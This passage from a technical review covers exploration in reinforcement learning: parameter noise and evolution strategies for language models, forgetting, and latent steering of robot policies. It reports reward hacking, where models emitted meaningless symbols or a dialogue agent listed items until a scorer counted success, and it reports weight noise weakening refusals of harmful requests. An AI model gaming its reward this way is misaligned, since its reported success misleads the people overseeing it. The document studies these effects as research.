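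The same trade-off was less favourable for Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model. Parameter noise raised its average at 256 attempts from 72.0% to 72.5% but cut its single-attempt accuracy from 33.8% to 31.9%. The method therefore suits developers who can generate many answers and check them automatically, as in proof search or code with tests, but it might reduce accuracy for those whose users see only one answer.

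Bai and colleagues argue that parameter noise helps more as answers get longer, because longer answers give separate random choices more chances to cause errors. At 256 attempts, parameter noise beat the best training temperature by 0.1 points on a benchmark where answers averaged 738 tokens, and by 8.9 points on AIME 2024, where they averaged 1,978. But the advantage was 2.2 points at 923 tokens and only 0.6 at 1,030, so the trend depends heavily on AIME 2024, which is a small benchmark.

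They also examined AIME problems that the original model had failed in all 300 attempts and the PSN-GRPO model had solved at least once. Using Google's Gemini model, they found approaches in the successful answers that were absent from the original model's attempts. This is some evidence of new strategies, but the comparison is with the model before reinforcement learning, so ordinary GRPO might have found some of them too.

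### Several perturbed models per question

Venkatkrishna and colleagues extend the idea in 3PO, a family of three methods that learn a separate amount of noise for each weight. Two of the methods use several perturbed models in each update.

The noise comes from an optimizer called IVON, which maintains a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}},$$

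where $h$ estimates how sharply the training loss curves along that weight, $\delta$ is a small constant, and $\lambda$ sets the overall scale. Weights to which the loss is sensitive therefore receive less noise. With the starting value of $h = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 10^9$, the noise begins at about 0.001 per weight.

The three methods differ in how they share out the noise. Each has 16 answers per question to work with.

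- B3PO draws one perturbed model per update, which writes all 16 answers. This is close to PSN-GRPO, with learned noise in place of a scheduler.
- M3PO draws four perturbed models, which write four answers each. It scores each model's answers separately and averages the four gradients.
- C3PO also draws four models with four answers each, but scores all 16 answers as one group.

Suppose that one of the four perturbed models solves a problem every time and the other three never do. Under M3PO, each model's four answers all receive the same reward, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. C3PO pools all 16 answers, of which four are correct, so the update moves towards the successful model's answers. However, the pooled answers come from models with different likelihoods, and C3PO's training made no progress without a correction for this.

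Venkatkrishna and colleagues first fine-tuned two base models on about two million worked examples, then trained them on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the average single-attempt accuracy on six benchmarks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.99 (0.51) | 45.37 (0.35) |
| B3PO | 42.73 (0.48) | 46.19 (0.37) |
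| M3PO | 43.22 (0.49) | 46.39 (0.36) |
| C3PO | 44.04 (0.46) | 46.88 (0.38) |

C3PO gained 1.05 points on Olmo and 1.51 on Qwen. If the errors are independent, these gains are about 1.5 and 2.9 times the standard error of the difference, so the Olmo result alone could easily be chance. The standard errors also measure only variation in sampling answers from a finished model, not variation between training runs. For Olmo, Venkatkrishna and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with three random seeds. C3PO scored higher each time, by 0.89 points on average ($p = 0.027$), so the gain is probably real, but small. B3PO scored below GRPO on Olmo, by much less than the standard error.

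Results were similar for code generation, where the Olmo model started out weaker. C3PO solved 15.2% of the problems in a recent benchmark, compared with 13.8% for GRPO.

For judging coherence, the answers produced during training matter more than the final scores. Venkatkrishna and colleagues call an answer malformed if a program can extract no result from it, often because the model repeated itself until it ran out of space. They compared each method with GRPO question by question, counting a win when the method produced fewer malformed answers. M3PO and C3PO consistently won, and they also produced fewer incorrect answers. B3PO tended to produce more malformed answers late in training. A method that raises the temperature when the model becomes too predictable did worse than GRPO throughout. A bonus for unpredictability kept late answers well formed, but many were wrong. These comparisons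 don't show how common malformed answers were, so a developer with a strict limit on them would still need the rate.

C3PO is very sensitive to the noise scale. Lowering $\lambda$ from $10^9$ to $10^8$ makes the initial noise about three times larger, and on Olmo this reduced C3PO's accuracy to zero. The Qwen model was already unstable at $10^9$ and needed $10^{10}$. Learning the noise during reinforcement learning also seems to matter, since C3PO with equal, fixed noise on every weight scored 42.12 on Olmo, below plain GRPO. Learning the noise distribution beforehand, during fine-tuning, brought no clear benefit.

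Token sampling was still necessary. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues drew a new model for each of the 16 answers and always chose its most probable token, training became very unstable. C3PO also took about 1.5 times as long per step as GRPO, even with almost the same amount of computation, because current software is slow at running several versions of one model.

### Learning from rewards alone

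PSN-GRPO and 3PO perturb the weights to collect data, then calculate a gradient in the usual way. Evolution strategies do not calculate a gradient. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied them to all the weights of a language model as follows.

1. Make $N$ perturbed copies of the model, $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_n$, with independent normal noise $\varepsilon_n$ on every weight.
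2. Let each copy answer the training questions, always choosing its most probable token, and record its total reward.
3. Standardise the rewards across the copies, as GRPO does across answers, which gives a score $Z_n$ for each copy.
4. Move the weights towards the perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n.$$

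Step 2 doesn't sample tokens randomly, so all the variation comes from the weights. The update doesn't require likelihoods, and the computer uses far less memory because it doesn't store information for calculating gradients. It can also recreate each perturbation from a random seed instead of storing it.

Earlier work with evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues needed a population of only 30 for models with billions. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, they raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 31.2% to 66.8%, while GRPO reached at most 54.2%.

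Later comparisons found less of an advantage for evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same evolution-strategy code on four mathematics and reasoning tasks with two small models. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached 56.4%, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported 14.8% for GRPO with the same model. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from how well each group set up GRPO.

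### Reward hacking and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the two methods would exploit a badly specified reward. They trained a model to answer briefly, rewarding it only for how closely its answer matched the length of a short correct one, so the answer did not have to be right. Under GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none, the model sometimes wrote short strings of meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. The model trained with evolution strategies never wrote such strings in the reported runs, even without a KL penalty. At similar rewards of 0.92 and 0.91, the evolved model had a KL divergence from the original model of 0.81, against 1.59 for GRPO.

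Their explanation is that evolution strategies optimise the average reward over a neighbourhood of models, so a trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights scores poorly because it fails in most perturbed copies. This is plausible for fragile tricks, but a trick that survives small changes to the weights would not be penalised this way. With only one model and one crude reward tested, we can't tell how often each kind occurs.

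In January 2026 Abdi and colleagues reported that training a language model with evolution strategies can erode an earlier ability. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Evolution strategies also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to this drift, but note that they tracked only one earlier ability and that larger populations would make the results less noisy.

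A reply in April explained where the drift comes from. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, point out that most directions in weight space have little effect on the reward. In those directions the scores $Z_n$ are effectively random, so each update is a random step and the steps accumulate. After $T$ updates of a model with $d$ weights, the expected squared distance is

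$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}.$$

They trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, for 100 iterations each, with $\alpha = 0.00075$ and $N = 30$. For random rewards, the formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so random rewards would have produced almost all of the movement. After the first 100 iterations, each weight had moved by about 0.0014, nearly the size of one exploratory perturbation (0.0015). GRPO moved the weights by 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the fourth.

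The effect on other abilities was mixed. Over the four tasks, the evolved model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. But on an instruction-following test, the evolved model improved from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO's score fell to 78.4%. The evolved model clearly got worse at the tasks it had learned first when trained for 300 iterations per task, but not when trained for 100.

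Hoy and colleagues also help to explain how the brevity experiment could show both low KL divergence and forgetting. On Countdown, evolution strategies changed the model's answers slightly less than GRPO did, in line with the earlier finding. But when the model was trained on mathematics, its answers to chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 under evolution strategies, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. These effects varied greatly between random seeds. Low divergence on the training task is therefore no evidence that the model's behaviour elsewhere is unchanged.

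In August, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) published the most direct rebuttal, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They used evolution strategies to train four models on larger sets of mathematics problems. The weights moved 41 to 44 times as far as under GRPO, yet the models mostly kept their other abilities. In the three models trained on grade-school problems, the chance of finding a correct answer in 32 attempts rose on average across five unrelated tasks, but fell under GRPO. GRPO still had the higher average single-attempt accuracy in all four models. Ba and colleagues conclude that the earlier forgetting came from overfitting to a small training set, and that drift alone need not cause it.

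Their results do weaken the claim that evolution strategies always cause forgetting, but the overfitting explanation is less secure, because GRPO trained on the same 200 Countdown problems in January without forgetting. The contrast between 100 and 300 iterations fits either account, since longer training increases both overfitting and drift. Hoy and colleagues' experiment supports drift more directly. When they moved a model's weights in random directions, its accuracy on held-out tests declined much as it did along the direction that evolution strategies had taken, and overfitting cannot explain damage from a random direction. The largest model in the August study also lost a little accuracy on the task it was training on, from 91.8% to 91.0%, so the fact that it kept its other abilities is weak evidence about whether successful learning causes forgetting.

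According to the formula, fewer iterations, a larger population or a smaller step each reduce the random part of the drift. Ba and colleagues found that they could undo many of the smallest weight changes after training with little loss on the target task. In one Llama model, undoing every change up to 0.0015 cut the total distance by 38%, but the remaining distance was still 27 times GRPO's. Accuracy on the training task can stay level while unrelated abilities decline, so users of the method should test those abilities at several points during the run.

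### Random noise and safety training

The constraints in these experiments were mostly that answers be well formed and correct, and that the model still do well on other tests. None of these measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Language models learn to refuse in a separate stage of training, and a perturbation could weaken refusal while leaving arithmetic intact.

Research on finished models suggests that random noise in the weights can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. According to one automatic judge, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 10.7% to 14.7% at the lowest noise level and 16.7% at the highest. According to another, it rose from 8.3% to 11.0% and 22.3%. The noise also reduced general ability. Perplexity, which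 is lower the better a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.3 to 10.4 at the lowest noise level and 20.8 at the highest, so even the mildest noise was strong enough to show in ordinary use.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the idea of a "safety basin", found by moving a model's weights in random directions and measuring its safety at each distance. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the result: safety stays flat inside the basin and collapses abruptly at its edge. This seems different from the gradual rise that Liu and colleagues observed, so one cannot assume either that small noise is harmless or that there will be warning signs before safety collapses. The sensible test is to measure refusals at the noise scale that training will use.

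The method determines which model needs the test. PSN-GRPO discards its noise after each batch, so the perturbed models matter mainly if they can act on the outside world during training, for example by running commands. Evolution strategies leave accumulated random drift in the final weights, and that drift can grow as large as the exploratory noise, so the model at risk is the one that users receive.

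Perturbing the weights can also help make safety training more robust. After ordinary safety training, Liu and colleagues applied a short second stage that resembles an evolution strategy. It perturbs the most sensitive layers in opposite directions and moves the weights towards whichever perturbation gives the lower safety loss. Under the strongest weight noise, compliance with harmful requests fell from 12.0% to 10.7% on one measure but rose from 14.7% to 15.6% on another. Results under other disturbances, such as storing the weights at lower precision, were mostly better. This stage used a loss that measured safety, whereas an evolution strategy rewarded only for correct arithmetic gets no signal when refusals weaken.

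## Exploring in the latent space of a policy learned from demonstrations

Noise in a language model's weights can change anything the model does, including abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Exploring in latent space leaves the trained model's weights unchanged. A developer trains a decoder on demonstrations, freezes it, and uses reinforcement learning only to train a small policy that chooses the latent. Every action still comes from the decoder, so the developer hopes that even an unusual latent will produce an action the demonstrator might have taken.

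### Dialogue agents that choose latents instead of words

An early version of the idea was meant to keep dialogue agents intelligible. Agents trained with reinforcement learning to treat each word as an action often drifted into replies that nobody could understand. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) instead had the agent choose one latent per reply, so a 20-word reply counted as one decision rather than 20. In the experiments, the latent had ten variables with 20 possible values each, which allows about 10 trillion combinations. A decoder trained on human conversations then wrote the reply. Reinforcement learning updated only the part of the network that chose the latent.

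The experiments used MultiWoz, a collection of recorded conversations in which people ask for things such as train times. An agent succeeded if it gave a suitable recommendation and all the requested information. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the model predicts human replies, and BLEU measures how much the wording of its replies overlaps with that of the human ones.

| Agent | Success | Perplexity | BLEU |
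|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses words, before reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Chooses words, after | 79.1% | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Chooses latents, before | 57.4% | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Chooses latents, after | 79.2% | 5.22 | 12.8 |

The two agents ended with the same success rate, but the one that chose words did it by listing train numbers and places until the scoring program counted the dialogue as a success. The agent that chose latents still wrote normal sentences. Its BLEU score fell by a third, but some of that drop is harmless, because an agent that gives more information than the human did will also use different words.

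In a second test, the agents negotiated with a simulated partner over how to divide some objects. Word-level training cut the number of different replies from 109 to 5, because the agent learned that the partner gave in to repeated demands for the hat and the ball. The latent agent went from 58 different replies to 202 and scored nearly as high (7.27, against 7.61 for the word-level agent).

The latent agent needed varied latents to learn from. Its best reward in the negotiation was only 4.23 without a penalty that kept the latent distribution broad during pretraining. Continuous latents also worked less well than the 20-valued ones, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that training had pushed the continuous latents into regions the decoder had never encountered. The next section covers this problem.

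### Learning from a fixed dataset

A robot that learns only from recorded data has a related problem. Its critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, can be badly wrong about actions missing from the data. A policy trained to maximise the critic's estimate will favour actions whose reward the critic overestimates, and the robot runs no new trials that could correct the error.

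To keep a policy's actions close to the recorded data, Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, let the policy choose only latents. They first trained a conditional variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses each recorded action into a latent and whose decoder rebuilds the action from the latent and the state. Training also kept the latents close to a standard normal distribution. They then froze the decoder and trained a policy that could choose only latents between −2 and 2 in every coordinate. Latents in this range are common under the normal distribution, so the decoded actions should be common in the data.

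The usual alternative is to penalize divergence between the policy and the data, which discourages rare actions even when they are good. A latent policy can choose a rare action every time without penalty, as long as the decoder can produce it. Zhou and colleagues trained a real robot to slide its gripper along the edge of a cloth, using about 7,000 steps of mostly poor data and 300 steps from an expert policy. Plain imitation failed, but PLAS performed about as well as the expert.

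PLAS also has an optional layer that corrects each decoded action by up to $\epsilon$, which lets the policy take actions outside the data. Actions in the simulated tests ranged from −1 to 1. With data from a mediocre Walker2D policy, allowing corrections of up to 0.1 raised the score from 44.6 to 66.9, so staying strictly inside the data can limit performance. With similar data for Hopper, corrections of up to 0.05 helped a little, but corrections of up to 0.5 cut the score from 32.9 to 2.1.

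### Diffusion and flow policies

Most newer work uses diffusion or flow policies as decoders, because these imitate complicated demonstrations better. To train a diffusion policy, a program adds noise to demonstrated actions and teaches a network to predict that noise. To act, the policy starts from a vector of pure noise $x_T$ and removes the noise in steps:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_t\,(x_t - \beta_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, s)) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t.$$

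Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are fixed coefficients, and $\sigma_t\epsilon_t$ is a little fresh noise. If $\sigma_t$ is set to zero, the action depends only on the state and the starting noise. The starting noise is then the latent $w$, and the process is a decoder $a = D(s,w)$.

By design, a flow policy is deterministic once its starting vector is chosen. In a common version, a network learns to predict the direction of the straight line from a random vector to a demonstrated action, given a point on that line. To act, the policy starts from a new random vector and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

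Both kinds of policy can represent several good options. Suppose demonstrators steer a robot past a post, half the time to the left (−1) and half the time to the right (+1). A normal distribution fitted to these actions has its mean at 0, which steers the robot into the post. A flow policy can turn negative latents into actions near −1 and positive latents into actions near +1. If the right-hand route turns out to be faster, a second policy only has to learn to choose positive latents.

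### How DSRL chooses the latent

Wagenmaker and colleagues call their version of this Diffusion Steering via Reinforcement Learning, or DSRL. They treat the frozen decoder as part of the robot's surroundings. If $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state and $r$ the reward, then choosing latents is an ordinary decision problem with

$$P_W(s' \mid s,w) = P(s' \mid s, D(s,w)), \qquad r_W(s,w) = r(s, D(s,w)).$$

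Almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve this problem without access to the decoder's internals. It only needs to submit a state and a latent and receive an action, so it would work even if a company offered its policy only over the internet. It also avoids computing gradients through the many denoising steps, which takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable. Wagenmaker and colleagues ran pi-0, a generalist robot policy with 3.3 billion weights, on a remote server and trained the latent policy on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Fine-tuning all of pi-0's weights takes about 70 GB.

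The simplest version, DSRL-SAC, applies Soft Actor-Critic directly to the latents. This wastes some information because many latents can decode to the same action, which Wagenmaker and colleagues call noise aliasing. In the example of the post, latents of 0.5 and 1.2 both send the robot to the right, so a trial with one reveals the value of the other, but an algorithm that uses only latents has to try both to learn this. A second version, DSRL-NA, exploits noise aliasing with two critics, $Q_A$ for actions and $Q_W$ for latents.

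1. The latent policy chooses $w$, the decoder turns it into $a$, and the robot executes $a$. The algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state, but has no need to store the latent.
2. It trains $Q_A(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\,Q_A(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that the latent policy and decoder would now produce in the next state.
3. It draws fresh latents from a standard normal distribution, decodes them in stored states, and trains $Q_W(s,w)$ to match $Q_A(s, D(s,w))$.
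4. It adjusts the latent policy towards latents that $Q_W$ rates highly.

Step 3 runs without the robot and only requires more calls to the decoder. It lets the algorithm estimate the value of latents it has never tried, as long as they decode to actions it has data on. On a simulated assembly task, DSRL-SAC needed about twice as many samples as DSRL-NA. The action critic can also learn from demonstrations and old logs, which record actions but not latents. Adding this data roughly halved the number of new samples needed on two simulated tasks.

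Both versions can use the latent policy's own likelihood instead of the probability density of the decoded action, which is hard to compute. A later section discusses that density.

Large action chunks make the search harder. Pi-0 plans up to 50 steps at a time with 32 numbers per step, so its latent has 1,600 coordinates. Wagenmaker and colleagues let the latent policy choose 32 numbers and repeated them for every step. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) instead nudges the latent in different directions before training and measures how much the decoded actions change. The latent policy then controls only the few directions with the largest effect, and the rest of the latent stays random.

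### Results on robots and in simulation

For their first real-robot test, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on ten human demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 episodes of DSRL. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, but with only ten trials, the true success rate after DSRL could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. RLPD, an algorithm that started from the same demonstrations but learned directly in action space, failed all ten trials, even when a person corrected it during training.

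With pi-0, 80 episodes raised success at switching on a toaster from 5 of 20 trials to 18 of 20. For putting a spoon on a plate, 65 episodes raised it from 15 of 20 to 19 of 20, which could easily be chance. All the real-robot tests used DSRL-SAC, so the second critic did not contribute to these results.

DSRL reached near-optimal performance in simulated walking and manipulation tasks with 5 to 10 times fewer samples than earlier methods for training diffusion policies. This is the strongest evidence for its sample efficiency, because the experiments used five random seeds each and most of the competing methods started from the same pretrained policy.

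Results from fixed datasets were more mixed. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested ten simulated tasks, and DSRL had the best or nearly the best score on about half of them. The unsteered flow policy scored zero on nine of the ten, but steering raised its score to 88% on a scene-rearranging task and 53% on a task of moving two cubes. The decoder could evidently produce good actions, although random latents almost never produced enough of them in a row. But on the largest ant maze and a 3-by-3 button puzzle, DSRL also scored zero, while other methods reached 27% and 16%. So when a base policy scores zero, a developer can't tell from that score whether steering will work. Wagenmaker and colleagues say they have no clear way to predict this, and that a policy trained on very narrow data may leave too few actions to choose from.

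### A shared representation for latents and actions

DSRL-NA's latent critic has to keep catching up with an action critic that is itself changing. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging*, published a method, LARBRID, that replaces the two critics with one. They assume that some set of features $\phi(s,a)$ describes the world so well that both the reward and the probability of each next state are linear in the features. The value of an action is then linear too:

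$$Q(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \zeta \rangle.$$

The features of a latent are defined as the features of the action it decodes to, $\psi(s,w) = \phi(s, D(s,w))$. It follows that

$$Q(s, D(s,w)) = \langle \psi(s,w), \zeta \rangle,$$

so the same weights $\zeta$ give the value of actions and latents. Liang and colleagues call this the Bridge Equation.

A latent and the action it decodes to have equal values in any environment because they have the same consequences. The linear assumption is more useful because its features depend only on how the world works, not on the current policy. The algorithm can therefore match latents to actions once, using the features, even though the values keep changing. The algorithm still has to learn $\phi$ from data and, if the decoder is a black box, train a second network to predict $\psi$. Aliasing then becomes a problem of learning accurate features, which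 is easier but can still fail.

In simulation, LARBRID scored at least 21% higher than its competitors on HalfCheetah and about 70% higher than DSRL on a difficult task for two robot arms. It also learned faster than DSRL on three simulated tasks with pi-0. When Liang and colleagues put a separate latent critic back in, learning on HalfCheetah became slower and ended at a lower score, which suggests that part of the gain came from the shared representation. LARBRID requires more computation per training step.

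LARBRID is limited by its decoder. In another test, five flow policies started with no successes. After a million steps of practice, success rates reached 99% or 100% on three tasks but stayed at zero on a humanoid maze and on ant soccer. Liang and colleagues suspect that, in the maze, the pretrained policy did not cover the right trajectories and the learned features were too poor. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the decoder can reproduce an optimal policy and that the features are known, whereas the practical algorithm has to learn them.

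A variant called LARBRID-I did solve the humanoid maze, with 96% success from fixed data against 34% for DSRL. But it trains a policy that outputs actions directly, starting from an imitation of the flow policy. Its actions don't have to pass through a frozen decoder, so its results are not evidence about what a latent policy can do with one.

### Does every latent decode to a demonstrated action?

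The case for using latent exploration to respect constraints rests on an argument that Wagenmaker and colleagues make about learning from fixed data. They write that a normally trained diffusion policy "will only output in-distribution actions", so every latent must decode to an action like those in the data. The latent policy can then search freely without the action critic ever having to evaluate an unfamiliar action. If the argument holds, exploration stays within the support of the demonstrations without any penalty or check.

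The argument needs several premises, the first being that the decoder would plausibly have met the latent in training. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore confine each coordinate to a range, usually between ±1 and ±3 for learning by trial and error and between ±0.5 and ±1.5 for fixed data. For fixed data, they tuned the range separately for each task to set how cautious the policy should be. This setting would be unnecessary if every latent gave an in-distribution action. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) raises the related objection that DSRL's latent policy effectively replaces the distribution used in pretraining, which the next section discusses.

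The decoder must also have learned the right distribution for the robot's current state. Demonstrations cover only some states, and steering can lead the robot to others, where the decoder has no demonstrated actions to imitate.

Even with a perfect decoder and ordinary latents, the argument is about which actions are possible, not how often they occur. In the example of the robot and the post, the decoder's output changes continuously with the latent, so some latents between those for "left" and those for "right" must steer straight ahead. Suppose these are the latents between −0.01 and 0.01. A standard normal distribution produces one of them 0.8% of the time. But if training is moving the latent policy from the left-hand route to the right-hand one, and its latents currently have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it will choose one of them 8% of the time, even though they lie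 at the centre of the distribution the decoder was trained on. In the same way, reinforcement learning can make a demonstrator's rare mistake common if the mistake earns a high reward.

The demonstrations themselves also have to respect the constraint, as the first section explained. Even then, the decoder is not guaranteed to respect it. If the demonstrators never sent the motor in that section's example a command above 0.95, the decoder would probably seldom exceed 1.0, but it could. A hard limit therefore still requires clipping, even with a frozen decoder.

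### The cost of staying close

Some direct evidence suggests that steered actions stay near the original policy's. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, fine-tuned a newer generalist policy, pi-0.5, on one demonstration of each of ten long simulated tasks. They compared DSRL with their own method, MIDAS, which trains a second policy to edit the actions that the frozen policy proposes. In one critical state, they drew 33 actions from each method and measured the distance to the nearest actions of the original policy. The distance was 0.02 for DSRL and 4.54 for MIDAS, compared with 0.01 between the original policy's own actions.

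In that state, however, all the actions from the original policy and DSRL failed, while MIDAS found a successful action far away from them. Over the ten tasks, the original policy and DSRL each succeeded 33.5% of the time, and MIDAS succeeded 91.2% of the time. Kowshik and colleagues conclude that the correct action was outside the original policy's effective support, so steering could not reach it. They measured the distances in a single state, so the size of the gap in other states is unknown.

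Other comparisons favour steering. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that a method of correcting pi-0's actions barely improved it on two simulated tasks where DSRL did very well. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), which trains generalist policies to cope with delays in computing their actions, also reports much faster improvement with DSRL than with learned corrections. The quality of the starting policy probably explains part of the disagreement, since a policy trained on one demonstration has few good actions to select. It doesn't explain all of it, because DSRL's results in the MIDAS comparison were uneven even where the starting policy was decent, rising from 84% to 92% on one task and falling from 64% to 51% on another.

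A developer who trusts the demonstrations may accept this ceiling in exchange for predictable behaviour. Giving the latent policy more to control can raise it. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) also lets the policy adjust signals inside the decoder, which generally sped up learning on six simulated tasks with pi-0. But the decoder was not trained with those adjusted signals, so the argument that its outputs must be in-distribution no longer applies.

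### Latents learned from video

Some researchers instead use "latent action" to mean a code inferred from video that has no record of the robot's commands. One network takes two frames and produces a latent that describes the change between them, and another uses the first frame and the latent to predict the second. A decoder trained on a small set of recordings labelled with commands then converts latents into motor commands. This lets developers use large collections of video, including failed attempts.

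In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), Ki, Chen and colleagues showed why reinforcement learning on such latents is unreliable. Each latent stands for an outcome, which may be possible in one state but impossible in another. When they took latents that had worked in one state and searched for commands to produce the same change in a different state, 73% of the attempts missed by more than their error threshold. Points between two achievable latents were often unachievable as well. A policy that only maximises the critic's estimate can therefore choose a latent whose outcome the robot cannot achieve, and the decoder will return a command that produces a different outcome.

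Aliasing also does more harm here than in DSRL. Ki and colleagues found that at least two substantially different sequences of commands led to 95% of the outcomes they sampled, and sequences that lead to the same outcome share a latent. Two movements may end in the same position while using very different motor forces. The latent policy cannot choose between them, so it cannot learn to respect a limit on force.

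Their method, LAPIS, avoids impossible latents by learning only from state-latent pairs that occur in the data. It keeps the pairs that a critic rates above a threshold and trains a flow policy to imitate them. They prove that if the world is deterministic and the decoder reproduces the recorded outcomes exactly, an improvement among such latents also improves the robot's real behaviour. To show that the best latent policy is also the best physical one, they must further assume that the reward depends only on outcomes, which rules out penalties on force or effort.

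With commands recorded for only 1% of the trajectories, LAPIS moved a single cube successfully in 50% of trials, compared with 2% for the best competing method. With commands for 5%, it had the highest success rate on all five manipulation tasks. It did much worse than another latent method at guiding a simulated ant through mazes, where its conservative planning seems to have hurt its performance. Staying close to the data keeps a robot's plans achievable but doesn't make them safe, because the data deliberately include failures.

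### Task success is not a count of violations

The DSRL, LARBRID and MIDAS experiments measured rewards or task completion but did not count safety violations. In the first robot test, for example, an episode was a success once the cube dropped into the bowl, whatever the arm had touched on the way. We therefore can't tell from the rise from 2 to 9 successes out of 10 whether collisions became more or less frequent.

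In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring safety. They used DSRL to teach a simulated robot local conventions for moving among pedestrians, such as keeping to the left, and tracked its success throughout 5,000 training episodes. Success meant reaching the goal without hitting anyone. They had trained the base policy only on successful episodes, so its demonstrations contained no collisions.

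DSRL kept the success rate near the base policy's level in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, where the robot had to cross a crowd of 15 people, the success rate dipped slightly at first. Two other methods, one that learned unrestricted corrections to the robot's actions and one that trained the diffusion policy itself, got markedly worse for at least part of training. A method that limits the size of its corrections came closer to DSRL, with almost no loss of performance in two scenarios, but its results varied more between random seeds.

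Nagahisa and colleagues then trained a physical robot for 500 episodes among virtual pedestrians. DSRL again largely preserved the success rate. The method with limited corrections earned a higher reward, but its success rate fell substantially when it learned to keep left. This is evidence that latent exploration can disrupt learned behaviour less during training, when a hard constraint is most at risk. But timeouts and collisions both counted as failures, so the success rate doesn't measure how many people the robot would have hit. And a method that preserves the base policy's success rate also preserves whatever collisions that policy already had.

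## When latents leave the region the decoder was trained on

The claim that latent exploration stays within the demonstrations' support depends first on the decoder receiving latents like those it was trained on, so Wagenmaker and colleagues limit each coordinate of the latent. This works reasonably well for a small policy, but for a large one the limit can admit latents that random sampling would never produce.

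### Ordinary latents in 1,600 dimensions

Pi-0's full latent has $d = 1{,}600$ coordinates. If each is an independent standard normal number, the squared length

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2$$

has mean $d = 1{,}600$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d} \approx 57$. Ordinary latents therefore have lengths very near 40, and more than 99% of them lie between 38 and 42.

A latent with every coordinate equal to 1.5 passes a per-coordinate limit of 1.5. None of its coordinates is unusual on its own, since 13% of standard normal numbers are further than 1.5 from zero. But its length is 60, and its squared length is 3,600, about 35 standard deviations above the mean. The limit also rejects almost every latent it should accept. An ordinary latent has about 214 coordinates beyond ±1.5, and the chance that a random draw has none is roughly 1 in $10^{100}$.

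The problem is milder in small policies. With 28 coordinates, a latent of 1.5 throughout is less than five standard deviations out.

A latent can be unusual in ways other than its length. For example, DSRL steers pi-0 with the same 32 numbers at all 50 steps, whereas in ordinary noise the steps are unrelated. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video models, points out that length is just one of many statistics of Gaussian noise, and also checks that no direction or frequency stands out. The table shows the results of three tests on several 1,600-dimensional latents.

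| Latent | Every coordinate within ±1.5 | Length between 38 and 42 | Steps unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random draw | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 in every coordinate | Yes | No (60) | No |
| 0 in every coordinate | Yes | No (0) | No |
| 32 random numbers repeated 50 times, scaled to length 40 | Almost never | Yes | No |
| Ordinary draw with 5.9 added to one coordinate | No | Yes (about 40) | Yes |

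The all-zero latent has the highest probability density, yet random draws almost never land near it. A rule that penalises only low density would not penalise this latent.

### Why latents drift

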